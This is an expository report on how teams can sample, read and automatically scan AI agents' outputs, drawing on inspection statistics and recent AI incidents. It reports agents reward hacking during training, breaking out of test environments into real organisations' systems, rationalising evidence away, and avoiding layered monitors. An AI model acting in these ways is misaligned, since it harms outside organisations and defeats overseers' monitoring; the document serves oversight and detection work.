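AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". This is worrying because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A maintainer may be warier of a stranger's code than those testers were of their own agent's requests, but one refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would catch such a change.

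### Fixing one loophole

Finding and fixing one problem can give a false sense that the work is done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from February 2026, when Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks to keep the model from relearning these behaviors.

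Anthropic does not say whether a person or a program noticed the notes. The repair left many other faults in place. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. Some of these problems may have been new, because Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could vet them. Even so, a team that finds one loophole by reading runs should keep reading after fixing it, and should include runs from other tasks.

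Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer. Training on flawed tasks can have serious consequences. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, the model became willing to attack outside systems in simulations. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree.

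Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI had the opposite problem with GPT-4o, when people were right but the company went with the automated results. Requiring whoever overrules a warning to write down what they checked could have helped in both cases.

### Incidents that went unnoticed for months

People find some failures only because another organisation reports a similar one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April, and affected three organisations.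 The two that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed anything.

The search had also missed a set of transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic discovered the omission and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic (2026) then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as these four.

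Only six of the 141,006 runs were of this kind, so a person who read 100 transcripts chosen at random would have had a 0.4% chance of opening one of them. A scanner was the right tool, but nobody ran this search until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it.

Reading was still necessary to understand the incidents, although Anthropic's first interpretation was wrong. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. After closer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

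Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the same reasoning also convinced them that nothing was real. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the results of individual actions without the preceding context. This suggests that a person should look at some tool outputs before reading the agent's explanation of them, although Anthropic did not test this with human readers.

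### What incident reports cannot show

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody decides to report it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only once the company knows about the incident, and that finding out can be very expensive. Companies that rarely search will have few incidents to report.

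Published incidents make people look better at noticing problems than they are. Suppose agents cause 100 problems and people notice 20 of them at the time. Companies publish ten of those. Later searches uncover five of the other 80, and companies publish all five. People noticed the problem at the time in two-thirds of the published cases, but in only a fifth of all cases. A story about an alert student is also more likely to attract attention than one about a reviewer who approved bad code and never found out.

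The GPT-4o case has a different bias. OpenAI had to explain the failure because so many people had seen it. The company has little reason to publish an investigation when testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, and the public usually wouldn't hear about a bad update that testers stopped. The known cases therefore tend to be those in which testers were right and the company ignored them, which may make testers' impressions seem more reliable than they are.

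Counting incidents by publication date can also mislead. Anthropic's four incidents happened between January and July 2026, but all became public from the end of July onwards, after OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. A count by publication date would show a sudden rise even if the behaviour had been equally common all year. The same caution applies to incident databases. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that sorts reports from one such database so that policymakers and researchers can follow trends, but the tool cannot include incidents that nobody reported.

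A single well-documented incident is enough to show that something can happen. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Estimating how often something happens also requires counting the runs in which it could have happened and searching them thoroughly.

AISI's report gives such a number, 10 in 122, but it is not a general rate. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122, so the rate was about 21% for that model and about 1% for all the others together. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such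 behaviour is under other conditions.

A team can avoid some of these biases in its own records by logging every inspection, including those that find nothing. When a reader says something feels off, the team should record it before anyone investigates and add the outcome later. It should also thoroughly check a random sample of the outputs that raised no concern, to find problems that readers missed. For agents that produce hundreds of outputs a week, such a log could soon give useful estimates. It would take much longer for decisions as rare as model releases. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

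## How many outputs to inspect, which ones, and when

A team whose agents produce hundreds of outputs a week can usually read only a small share of them. How much the team learns from that share depends on how common faults are, how often readers notice them, and how the team picks the outputs.

### The chance of finding at least one fault

Let q be the share of outputs with a fault and h the reader's hit rate. Reading a randomly chosen output leads to a find only if the output is faulty and the reader notices, which has a probability of qh. The chance of at least one find in n readings is therefore

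1 − (1 − qh)ⁿ

If a fault affects 2% of outputs (q) and a reader notices it in 40% of the affected outputs (h), 100 random readings have a 55% chance of finding it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes 373 readings, or about 31 hours at five minutes each. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ (qh) readings. A fault that affects one output in 1,000 would take 7,500 readings at the same h, so random reading is a poor way to look for very rare faults.

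The number of outputs to inspect depends as much on how often a reader catches a defect as on how often the defect occurs. Repair rates in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the defect. If a defect affected 2% of outputs, a reader would need to inspect about 200 outputs for a 95% chance of finding it at the 75% rate, and about 1,900 at the 8% rate.

The formula also assumes that a reader who misses a fault once has the same chance of catching it next time. Suppose that four readers in ten recognise a certain fault every time they see it, and the other six never do. The average hit rate is still 40%, but one person who does all 373 readings has only about a 40% chance of finding the fault. If five people do about 75 readings each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 85%. Splitting a sample among several readers takes no extra reading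 time in total, so it is an easy precaution.

### What a clean sample proves

If a reader finds no faults in 100 outputs, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3%. This figure comes from a rule that *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley, gave doctors. If none of n patients has a complication, one can be 95% confident that the complication rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the same rule to surgeons.

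This "rule of three" assumes that nobody overlooks a complication. For an imperfect reader, the upper bound is the fault rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ÷ h

If a reader checks 100 outputs and finds no faults, the upper bound on the share of faulty outputs is 3% for a perfect reader and 7.4% for one who catches 40% of faulty outputs. In a batch of 1,000, those bounds correspond to at most 30 and 74 faulty outputs, respectively. The weaker reader would need to check about 250 outputs without finding a fault to bring the bound down to 3%.

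An upper bound is not a best guess, however. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the bound in later calculations, in order to be conservative, can backfire. They recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the new sample with what people already knew. Suppose a team has thoroughly checked 100 similar outputs and found two faulty. A clean quick reading with a hit rate of 40% counts for roughly 0.4 of a thorough check, so 100 of them lower the estimate from 2% to about

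2 ÷ (100 + 40) = 1.4%

If the team budgeted for the 7.4% bound instead, it would expect five times as many faults and might hire reviewers it doesn't need. The bound is more useful for deciding whether a clean sample justifies reducing other checks.

### Quick or thorough readings

In ten hours, a person could read 120 outputs for five minutes each or 20 outputs for half an hour each. Suppose the hit rate is 40% for the quick readings and 80% for the thorough ones. With 2% of outputs faulty, the expected numbers of finds are

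120 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.96

20 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.32

The quick readings therefore find three times as many faults on average as the thorough readings, and their chance of finding at least one is 62%, compared with 28%.

But quick readings find nothing if the fault can't be seen in a quick reading. A thorough reading takes six times as long, so it is the better choice only if it is more than six times as likely to catch the fault. If a thorough reading catches the fault 80% of the time, a quick one would have to catch it less than about 13% of the time. Some faults are probably that easy to miss. In Braz and colleagues' code review experiment, only 3% of people who did an ordinary review found the password leak.

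The 40% and 80% are assumptions, because nobody has assigned people different reading times for agents' outputs and measured the results. The 80% may be too high. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found an average of 57% of defects.

Mixing quick and thorough readings is a reasonable hedge. A reader who spends 7.5 of the ten hours on 90 quick readings and the rest on five thorough ones expects 0.8 finds, only a sixth fewer than from quick readings alone. After ten weeks, this reader will have done 50 thorough readings. If 5% of outputs have a fault that only a thorough reading can reveal, the reader will have had an 87% chance of finding at least one such fault.

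### Estimating what readers missed

A team can estimate a reader's hit rate by planting faults in some of the outputs. If the reader finds 8 of 20 planted faults, the estimated hit rate is 40%. If the same reader finds six real faults, the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15, so the reader probably missed about nine.

Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate of the hit rate, which could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The six finds would then imply between 9 and 31 real faults. The estimated hit rate is also too high if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. Planting faults can also change the behaviour being measured. In Chen and Howe's first catch-trial experiment, people took 23 seconds to declare a display clear when they expected planted targets, compared with 14 seconds otherwise.

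Two readers can produce an estimate without any planted faults. Suppose they separately read the same outputs, one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's 12 faults. If that reader also found half of all the faults, there must be 20. The two readers found 16 different faults between them, so four remain unseen. In general, the estimated total is

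N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reader found and m is the number they both found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. Software researchers adopted it in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

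El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six versions of the method in simulated code inspections. They recommend a formula by Douglas Chapman that corrects for small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

This gives 19.4 for the example and still gives an answer when the two lists have nothing in common. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, argue for reporting a range as well as a single number. For the example, the usual approximation gives a range of 16 to 25 faults, so the readers may have missed between zero and nine.

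Even that range assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the readers' successes are independent. If the outputs contained another 20 faults that neither reader could recognise, the two lists would be the same, but the true total would be 40.

Faults that are hard but not impossible to find can also cause this problem. Some of El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulated documents had 10 easy faults and 20 hard ones. In one case, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy fault and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. On average, each would find about nine faults, including about five that both found. The basic formula would put the total at about 15, half the true number. The two inspectors would seem to have found more than 80% of the faults when they had found about 41%.

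The estimate can still lead to a good decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that a team usually wants to know whether to inspect something again, so the estimate only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. In their simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting anything twice.

The formula can instead overestimate the total number of faults when readers have different specialities. If one looks for security problems and the other for mishandled errors, few faults will be on both lists. For the estimate, both readers should therefore have the same broad task, and the team should count only confirmed faults.

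### Which outputs to read

A random sample gives every output the same chance of selection, so the results apply to all the outputs. But it may contain few of the outputs that matter most. If 100 of 1,000 outputs change payment code, a random sample of 50 will include only about five of them.

A stratified sample fixes this by drawing separately from each group. The team could read 25 payment changes and 25 of the other 900 outputs. If two of the payment changes and one of the others turn out to be faulty, the estimated overall rate is

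0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.4%

Dividing three faults by 50 readings would give 6%, which is too high because the sample contains a disproportionate number of payment changes.

Risk-based selection favours the outputs where reading should prevent the most harm per minute:

(q × h × cost of a missed fault) ÷ reading time

Suppose 2% of payment changes are faulty, a ten-minute reading catches 40% of the faults, and each missed fault causes 100 hours of work. Each reading then saves 48 minutes on average. Suppose also that 10% of documentation changes are faulty, a three-minute reading catches 60% of the faults, and each missed fault takes 15 minutes to repair later. Each reading then saves less than a minute on average, so the documentation isn't worth reading even though it is five times as likely to be faulty. The hit rate belongs in the formula because reading a dangerous output achieves little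 if the reader can't recognise what is wrong with it.

Anomaly-led selection picks outputs that look unusual, such as those from a very long run or with a surprisingly high score. It can find problems that nobody has thought of, but only if they make something the team measures look unusual. It would miss, for example, a figure that an agent invented in a report of normal length.

Selecting outputs by risk or anomaly will usually find more faults per hour than selecting them at random, but reviewers still need to read some random outputs. Otherwise, faults in the kinds of outputs that the selection rule skips will go unnoticed, and those outputs will continue to seem safe.

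*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) warns that contractors could escape inspection by making themselves expensive to inspect. In its model, an employer has a limited inspection budget and many contractors, half of whom are more expensive to inspect. With enough contractors, the employer's best policy under the model's assumptions is never to inspect the expensive half. Similarly, a team that ranks outputs by expected finds per minute will tend to skip long, tangled ones. If it also trains the agent on the inspection results, it may reward the agent for producing such outputs.

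The random part can be small. Suppose a team reads 120 outputs a week and picks 24 of them at random from those its risk rules ignore. If 5% of the ignored outputs have a particular fault, and readers notice it in 40% of the faulty outputs they read, the team has a 38% chance of finding the fault within one week and an 86% chance within four.

### Accepting whole batches, and reading all or nothing

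Factories have long inspected a random sample from a batch to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch. The purpose is to make that decision, not to estimate the fault rate. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military used this method for bullets in the Second World War because testing a bullet destroys it.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the simplest kind of plan, which has a sample size and an acceptance number, the most faulty items the sample may contain. Suppose a team reads 50 outputs from a large batch and accepts the batch if it confirms no more than one fault. These are the chances of accepting the batch:

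| Faulty outputs in the batch | Perfect reader | Reader with a 40% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 94% |
| 10% | 3% | 40% |

With a perfect reader, the plan almost always stops a batch with one faulty output in ten. With a more realistic reader, it lets through two in five such batches. Published plans designed for reliable measurements therefore give much less protection than stated when a team uses them for quick readings.

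To be useful, a batch also has to contain outputs of the same kind, rather than a week's mixture of bug fixes, reports and data analyses. Outputs from one version of an agent doing one kind of task may have similar faults, so a bad sample is a reason to hold back the rest.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming described conditions in which inspecting only a sample of a batch is never the cheapest policy. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* summarises his all-or-none rule from *Out of the Crisis*. If inspecting an item costs k₁ and letting a faulty one through costs k₂, a factory should inspect everything when the fault rate is above k₁ ÷ k₂ and nothing when it is below. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* similarly finds that, under certain conditions, the best plan for a production line with several stages is to inspect either the whole batch or none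 of it at each stage.

An imperfect reader raises the threshold. With the figures from the example of 970 outputs, a reading takes five minutes and causes an average of about one minute of work on false alarms. If a missed fault costs 20 hours and the reader catches 40% of faults, reading everything pays when the fault rate is above

6 ÷ (0.4 × 1,200) = 1.25%

Below that rate, reading costs more than it saves, at least as a way of approving outputs.

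Deming's rule depends on knowing the fault rate. If that rate is stable and the items are independent, the factory learns nothing new about the rest of the batch by inspecting a sample. Agents' fault rates are usually uncertain and can change with a new model or new instructions, so a random sample is worth inspecting for what it reveals about the current rate. Deming also assumes that a defective part makes the final product fail its test. Silent defects pass the test, so their cost includes the damage they do in use, which is harder to estimate.

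The all-or-none rule is most useful when a team applies it to each group of outputs separately. The team might read every change to payment code but approve spelling corrections unread, except for a small random sample that it reads to check that their fault rate is still low. In a 1942 recommendation quoted by NIST, Harold Dodge, who developed acceptance sampling, similarly wanted factories to inspect more when a characteristic is important and less when recent inspections have shown good quality.

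### Unpredictable timing

Inspection-game theory studies what happens when the inspected party can respond to the inspector's plan. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport as an example. A passenger either pays the fare f or travels without a ticket and risks a fine b. If inspectors check a share p of passengers, dodging the fare costs pb on average, so it stops being worthwhile at

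p = f ÷ b

With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would have to check 5% of passengers. If they recognised only 40% of invalid tickets, they would have to check 12.5%.

Munich's city treasurer complained that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets, so the checks were not purely random.

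Nursing homes respond similarly to predictable checks. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) studied American homes whose inspections come without notice but follow a fairly regular schedule. Homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and patients' survival followed the same pattern. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that making the timing unpredictable would increase effort as much as inspecting 10% more often.

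A simple way to make inspections unpredictable is to give each output the same chance of selection, such as one in ten, regardless of when the last inspection took place. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls such a plan "memoryless". Reading every tenth output covers the same share, but anyone who knows the pattern knows that the nine outputs after each inspection won't be inspected.

Random timing isn't always best. Avenhaus also considers an inspector who will do a thorough check at the end of a period and can make one quick visit before then. If the other party sees the visit and can wait until it is over, the inspector should choose a fixed time. If we ignore false alarms, the best time is halfway through the period for a perfect inspector and 29% of the way through for one with a hit rate of 40%. If the other party can't see the visit, the inspector should choose the time at random.

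Announcing the inspection policy can also help. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who publicly commit to a strategy. In one of Avenhaus's arms control models, a state that would otherwise sometimes break a treaty obeys it when the inspector makes such a commitment. A team could likewise announce what share of outputs it reads without revealing which ones.

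It is unclear how much of this applies to AI agents. An agent that starts each run afresh learns nothing from earlier inspections, so unpredictable inspections cannot deter it. Unpredictability matters more if developers use inspection results in training, or if the people who run the agents tidy up the work they expect someone to read. Random timing also helps regardless of anyone's motives, because a reader who looks only at Friday's outputs will miss a fault in a job that runs on Mondays.

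### When readers are at their best

The timing of an inspection also affects how many problems the inspector reports. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed thousands of food safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors reported 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection they did on the same day, or about 12% fewer at the fifth than at the first. They also reported about 5% fewer when an inspection risked making them work late. The study found no sign that inspectors were simply leaving the cleaner businesses until later.

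Each extra violation at one business also raised the number an inspector reported at the next by 1.5%. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar but very uncertain effect after visible failures. Ibanez and Toffel interpret the extra reports as closer scrutiny, but inspectors may also have become more willing to call something a violation.

The published version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* estimates that inspectors would report 11% more violations in an extreme scenario where the effects of the previous business doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. The *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* puts the increase at about 1% if each effect changed by only 10%. It also gives the average length of an inspection as 63 minutes, so the decline from one inspection to the next shouldn't be applied directly to five-minute readings.

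### A sample week

Suppose a team's agents produce 1,000 outputs a week and two people can each spend an hour a day reading them. That gives ten hours, which the team could divide like this:

| Kind of reading | Outputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick readings of random outputs | 30 | 150 minutes |
| Quick readings of high-risk outputs, 20 of them by both people | 40 | 300 minutes |
| Quick readings of unusual outputs | 10 | 50 minutes |
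| Thorough readings of random outputs that passed a quick reading | 3 | 90 minutes |
| Keeping the log | – | 10 minutes |

Over 13 weeks, this adds up to 390 quick readings of random outputs. If a quick reading catches a fault in 40% of the outputs that have it, that is enough for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of outputs. The thorough readings show what kinds of fault the quick ones miss.

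Both people read some of the same high-risk outputs because the two-reader estimate needs faults that both of them find. Over the same 13 weeks, they would both read 260 outputs. If 2% of those were faulty, they would probably both find only about one fault, which is too few for an estimate. If 10% were faulty, they would both find about four, which is enough for a rough estimate.

These rules cover how the two people do the reading:

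| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| For each output, write down one input or requirement that could expose a fault, and test it if possible | Tested on agent review, but without random assignment | Most participants who repaired a silent defect had first checked a risk specific to the task |
| Show readers the faults they missed once a week | Tested on agent review, but without a control group | Participants repaired more silent defects after they saw their results |
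| After finding a serious fault, read a high-risk output next | Tested on agent review, but inconclusive | Participants did better straight after a visible failure, and food inspectors reported more after a bad site |
| Read for half an hour, then do other work | Borrowed | Mackworth's clock watchers kept up their performance when they alternated watching with rest |
| Read high-risk outputs early in the day, and start nothing that could run late | Borrowed | Ibanez and Toffel's food inspectors reported less later in the day and when they risked working late |
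| Give two readers of the same code change different starting files | Borrowed | Reviewers of human code found one of two planted faults more often when it was in the first file |
| Pick the random outputs by computer, with equal chances | Borrowed | Nursing homes reduced their effort when they could predict inspections |
| Double the random sample for two weeks after a change of model or instructions | Conjecture | Dodge's advice suggests more inspection when quality is uncertain, but not how much |
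| Divide the week's readings in the proportions above | Conjecture | The formulas support a mixture, but the best proportions depend on the team's own fault rates and costs |

Evidence for the half-hour session rule is mixed, because the English breast screening trial found no decline within a batch. The rule is easy to follow, since the readers have only an hour a day anyway. A team with more time could test it by randomly assigning people to long or short sessions and comparing how many planted faults they find in each.

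The team should adjust the proportions as it logs more results. If random readings keep revealing faults in a group that the team considered safe, it should move that group to the high-risk outputs. If thorough readings often reveal serious faults that quick ones missed, the team should do fewer quick readings and more thorough ones.

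## Using AI to extend human inspection

The two readers in the sample week see 80 of 1,000 outputs. An AI company may read a far smaller share of what its agents do. AI News reports that by March 2026, OpenAI's automated monitor had scanned tens of millions of runs by the company's own coding agents and sent about 1,000 conversations to people, or fewer than one in 10,000. Many of those came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour.

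People also approve fewer individual actions than they used to. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the internet, and asks the user before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent answers these requests. In the paper's illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval to go outside the sandbox. The second agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, so it interrupted the user three times instead of 720.

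Even one person's agents can produce too much to read. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that an engineer at the software company Gusto started 2,425 Claude Code sessions between December and early August. Reading each for five minutes would take about 200 hours.

### Read, scan, read again

A scanner can search everything, but someone has to decide what it should look for. People and scanners can therefore take turns:

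1. People read a few outputs or transcripts without a checklist and note anything odd.
2. They choose one fault and define it, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
3. Someone writes a scanner for that fault, which may be a keyword search or a language model that applies the definition.
4. The scanner checks every output.
5. People read some of the flagged outputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones, mixed together so that they can't tell which are which.
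6. They correct the definition and run the scanner again.

The UK AI Security Institute worked in roughly this way on its 6,390 transcripts, although it had no fixed rules for the reading.

The unflagged outputs in step 5 are worth reading even though nearly all of them are sound, because the flagged outputs show only how many of the scanner's flags are right. If nobody reads the unflagged ones, the team can't tell whether a low count means that the fault is rare or that the scanner misses most cases.

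In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) worked with a collection of runs whose creators had told some agents to cheat. An agent that mentioned this instruction would give the answer away, so the researchers used a language model to find and remove such runs. They tuned it on 2,378 runs in which the agent had not cheated, and it flagged two, both correctly. They assumed that few of the other runs mentioned the instruction, but acknowledge that they did not check a random sample. If they had carefully read 100 randomly chosen unflagged runs and found no mention of it, they could have been 95% confident that the model had missed no more than about 70.

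Comparing a scanner with staff reports has a similar weakness. According to AI News, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported and some they had not. This is good evidence that the monitor catches problems people notice, but the comparison would not reveal problems that both the monitor and the staff missed.

### Correcting the scanner's count

A scanner misses some faulty outputs and flags some that are fine, so the share it flags usually differs from the share that are faulty. If people have measured both kinds of error, they can correct the flagged share, using the same method epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests.

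Let q be the true share of faulty outputs, H the scanner's hit rate and F its false alarm rate. The scanner then flags a share

p = qH + (1 − q)F

Solving this for q gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

With 5% of outputs flagged, a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 3%, the true rate is

(5% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%) = 2.6%

In a batch of 10,000 outputs, about 260 would be faulty. The scanner would find 208 of them and raise 292 false alarms, for a total of 500 flags.

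When faults are rare, the estimated fault rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead of 3%, the true fault rate would be 3.8%. The hit rate would have to be wrong by more than 20 percentage points to change the estimate as much. Measuring the false alarm rate precisely enough takes a lot of reading. Even if people had checked 1,000 sound outputs and the scanner had flagged 30 of them, the true fault rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

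The result can also be negative if the scanner flags fewer outputs than its false alarm rate predicts. Apart from chance, the likely reason is that the team measured the error rates on different kinds of output from those now being scanned. The team should measure them again whenever the agent or task changes.

A team can also estimate the true rate directly from the two groups it reads in step 5. In the example, 42% of the flagged outputs and 0.55% of the unflagged ones are faulty. Weighting these rates by group size gives 2.6% again. A sample of 200 unflagged outputs would contain only about one fault, and each additional fault would raise the estimate by almost half a percentage point. The team should therefore check any fault it finds there especially carefully.

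### Errors in the human labels

Both methods assume that the people's verdicts are right. If they aren't, the correction reproduces the readers' errors.

If readers of the same batch of 10,000 recognised every real fault but also called 1% of the sound outputs faulty, they would label about 357 outputs as faulty instead of 260. The scanner would correctly leave most of the extra 97 unflagged, but these would count as misses, so its hit rate would appear to be 59% instead of 80%. The corrected fault rate would be 3.6%, the same as the rate from the readers' labels.

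If readers instead miss exactly the faults that the scanner misses, they label only 208 outputs as faulty. The scanner then appears to have a hit rate of 100%, and the corrected rate is 2.1%. This could easily happen, because the people who wrote the definition may overlook the same faults when they read.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), three software engineers judged whether coding transcripts contained reward hacking. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If about half of the transcripts contained a hack, the engineers gave the same verdict about 89% of the time. Two people who each made independent errors in 6% of cases would agree about that often.

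A false positive rate of 6% does little harm when half of the transcripts contain hacks. But applied to the 9,740 sound outputs in the example, it would produce 584 false positives, more than twice the number of real faults. People would probably make fewer such errors when faults are rare, because they become more reluctant to report them. Still, a second person should try to confirm every reported fault, preferably by demonstrating it. This takes little time because readers flag few outputs, but it does not recover the faults they missed. Someone has to read a few of the unflagged outputs thoroughly to find those.

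### AI reviewers and trained detectors

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a transcript or finished output and judges it much as a person would. Deshpande and colleagues tested several on 517 transcripts, 268 of which contained at least one of 54 kinds of reward hacking. Another model wrote the synthetic transcripts, and engineers checked them. The reviewers judged the transcripts one at a time or in groups.

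The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% on single transcripts and 63% in the group test. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are right, and here it is averaged over hacked and clean transcripts. On a set this evenly split, random guessing would score about 50%, and a model that rarely flags anything can score lower than that even if its flags are reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single transcripts but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points in groups of ten. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

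The models were also better at identifying the type of hack when most transcripts in a group were clean. Human readers might benefit from seeing a suspicious run beside a few ordinary ones, although the experiment did not test this.

The AI reviewers often treated a hack as acceptable because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. A team could try to prevent this by removing the user's reaction before the review. The reviewers could also excuse bad behaviour if the agent was open about it. They identified changes to tests fairly well but did much worse on hacks that depended on context, such as misusing a tool. Deshpande and colleagues say people do well on both kinds, but their study excluded transcripts that the engineers had rejected, which probably made the remaining ones easier for people.

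Adding a second AI reviewer may not help much. Three models from different companies agreed with each other in 90.9% of cases, while repeated runs of the same model agreed in 90.1%. Some of this agreement comes from shared correct answers, but the similar rates suggest that using a different company's model adds little more independence than running the same model again.

A trained detector is a smaller program that learns from labelled examples. Belenky and colleagues trained one on a laptop in 15 hours. It maps each transcript to a point in an abstract space, with cheating runs close together and far from honest ones, and a simple classifier then separates the two groups. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 83% of the cheating runs, compared with 71% for a language model acting as a judge.

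Belenky and colleagues estimate that the judge costs about one cent per transcript and the detector about a ten-thousandth of that, so scanning 10,000 transcripts with the judge would cost only about $100 more. If 2.6% of those runs involved cheating, the detector would flag about 700, and reading each for five minutes would take 59 hours. The scanner's price therefore matters little unless there are millions of transcripts. The higher hit rate matters more, because reviewers would find about 30 more cheating runs with nearly the same amount of reading.

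These results may not hold when agents cheat without being told to. The agents in this collection were told to cheat, and a language model then removed references to this from their reasoning. The detector also relied heavily on that reasoning. Its hit rate fell from 83% to 9% when the reasoning was removed, and a new detector trained without the reasoning reached only 23%. This is a serious weakness if newer models increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning.

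Using both detectors helped a little. In a test with 167 cheating runs, the original detector caught 143. The detector trained without reasoning caught seven (29%) of the 24 the original missed, but added 43 false alarms.

The table compares these tools with the displays that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested on people:

| Form of help | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's steps | No clear evidence that people catch more errors | A sensible plan can hide a step that failed |
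| Links to evidence | No clear improvement in errors caught | They don't show what the agent overlooked |
| List of requirements and assumptions | Best result in a small first test, but no more errors caught in the final one | Ticks based on the agent's own account can create false confidence |
| AI reviewer | 71% of cheating runs caught at 5% false alarms | It may accept the user's or the agent's excuses |
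| Trained detector | 83% caught at 5% false alarms on the same test | It needs labelled examples and may depend on visible reasoning |

The first three help a person judge a given output, and the last two help decide which outputs to read. A detector can also suggest where in a transcript to start reading. Belenky and colleagues deleted one step of a transcript at a time and measured how much the detector's score changed, which shows which steps contributed most to a warning.

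### How flagged cases reach people

Large monitoring systems often use several tools in turn. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, in that order.

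This spares people many false alarms, but each layer can also discard a real problem. If the four layers worked one after another, and each independently passed on 90% of the real problems, people would see only about 66% of them. OpenAI therefore also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic inside the company. Outside testing also helps. In METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers with deep access to the system found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring.

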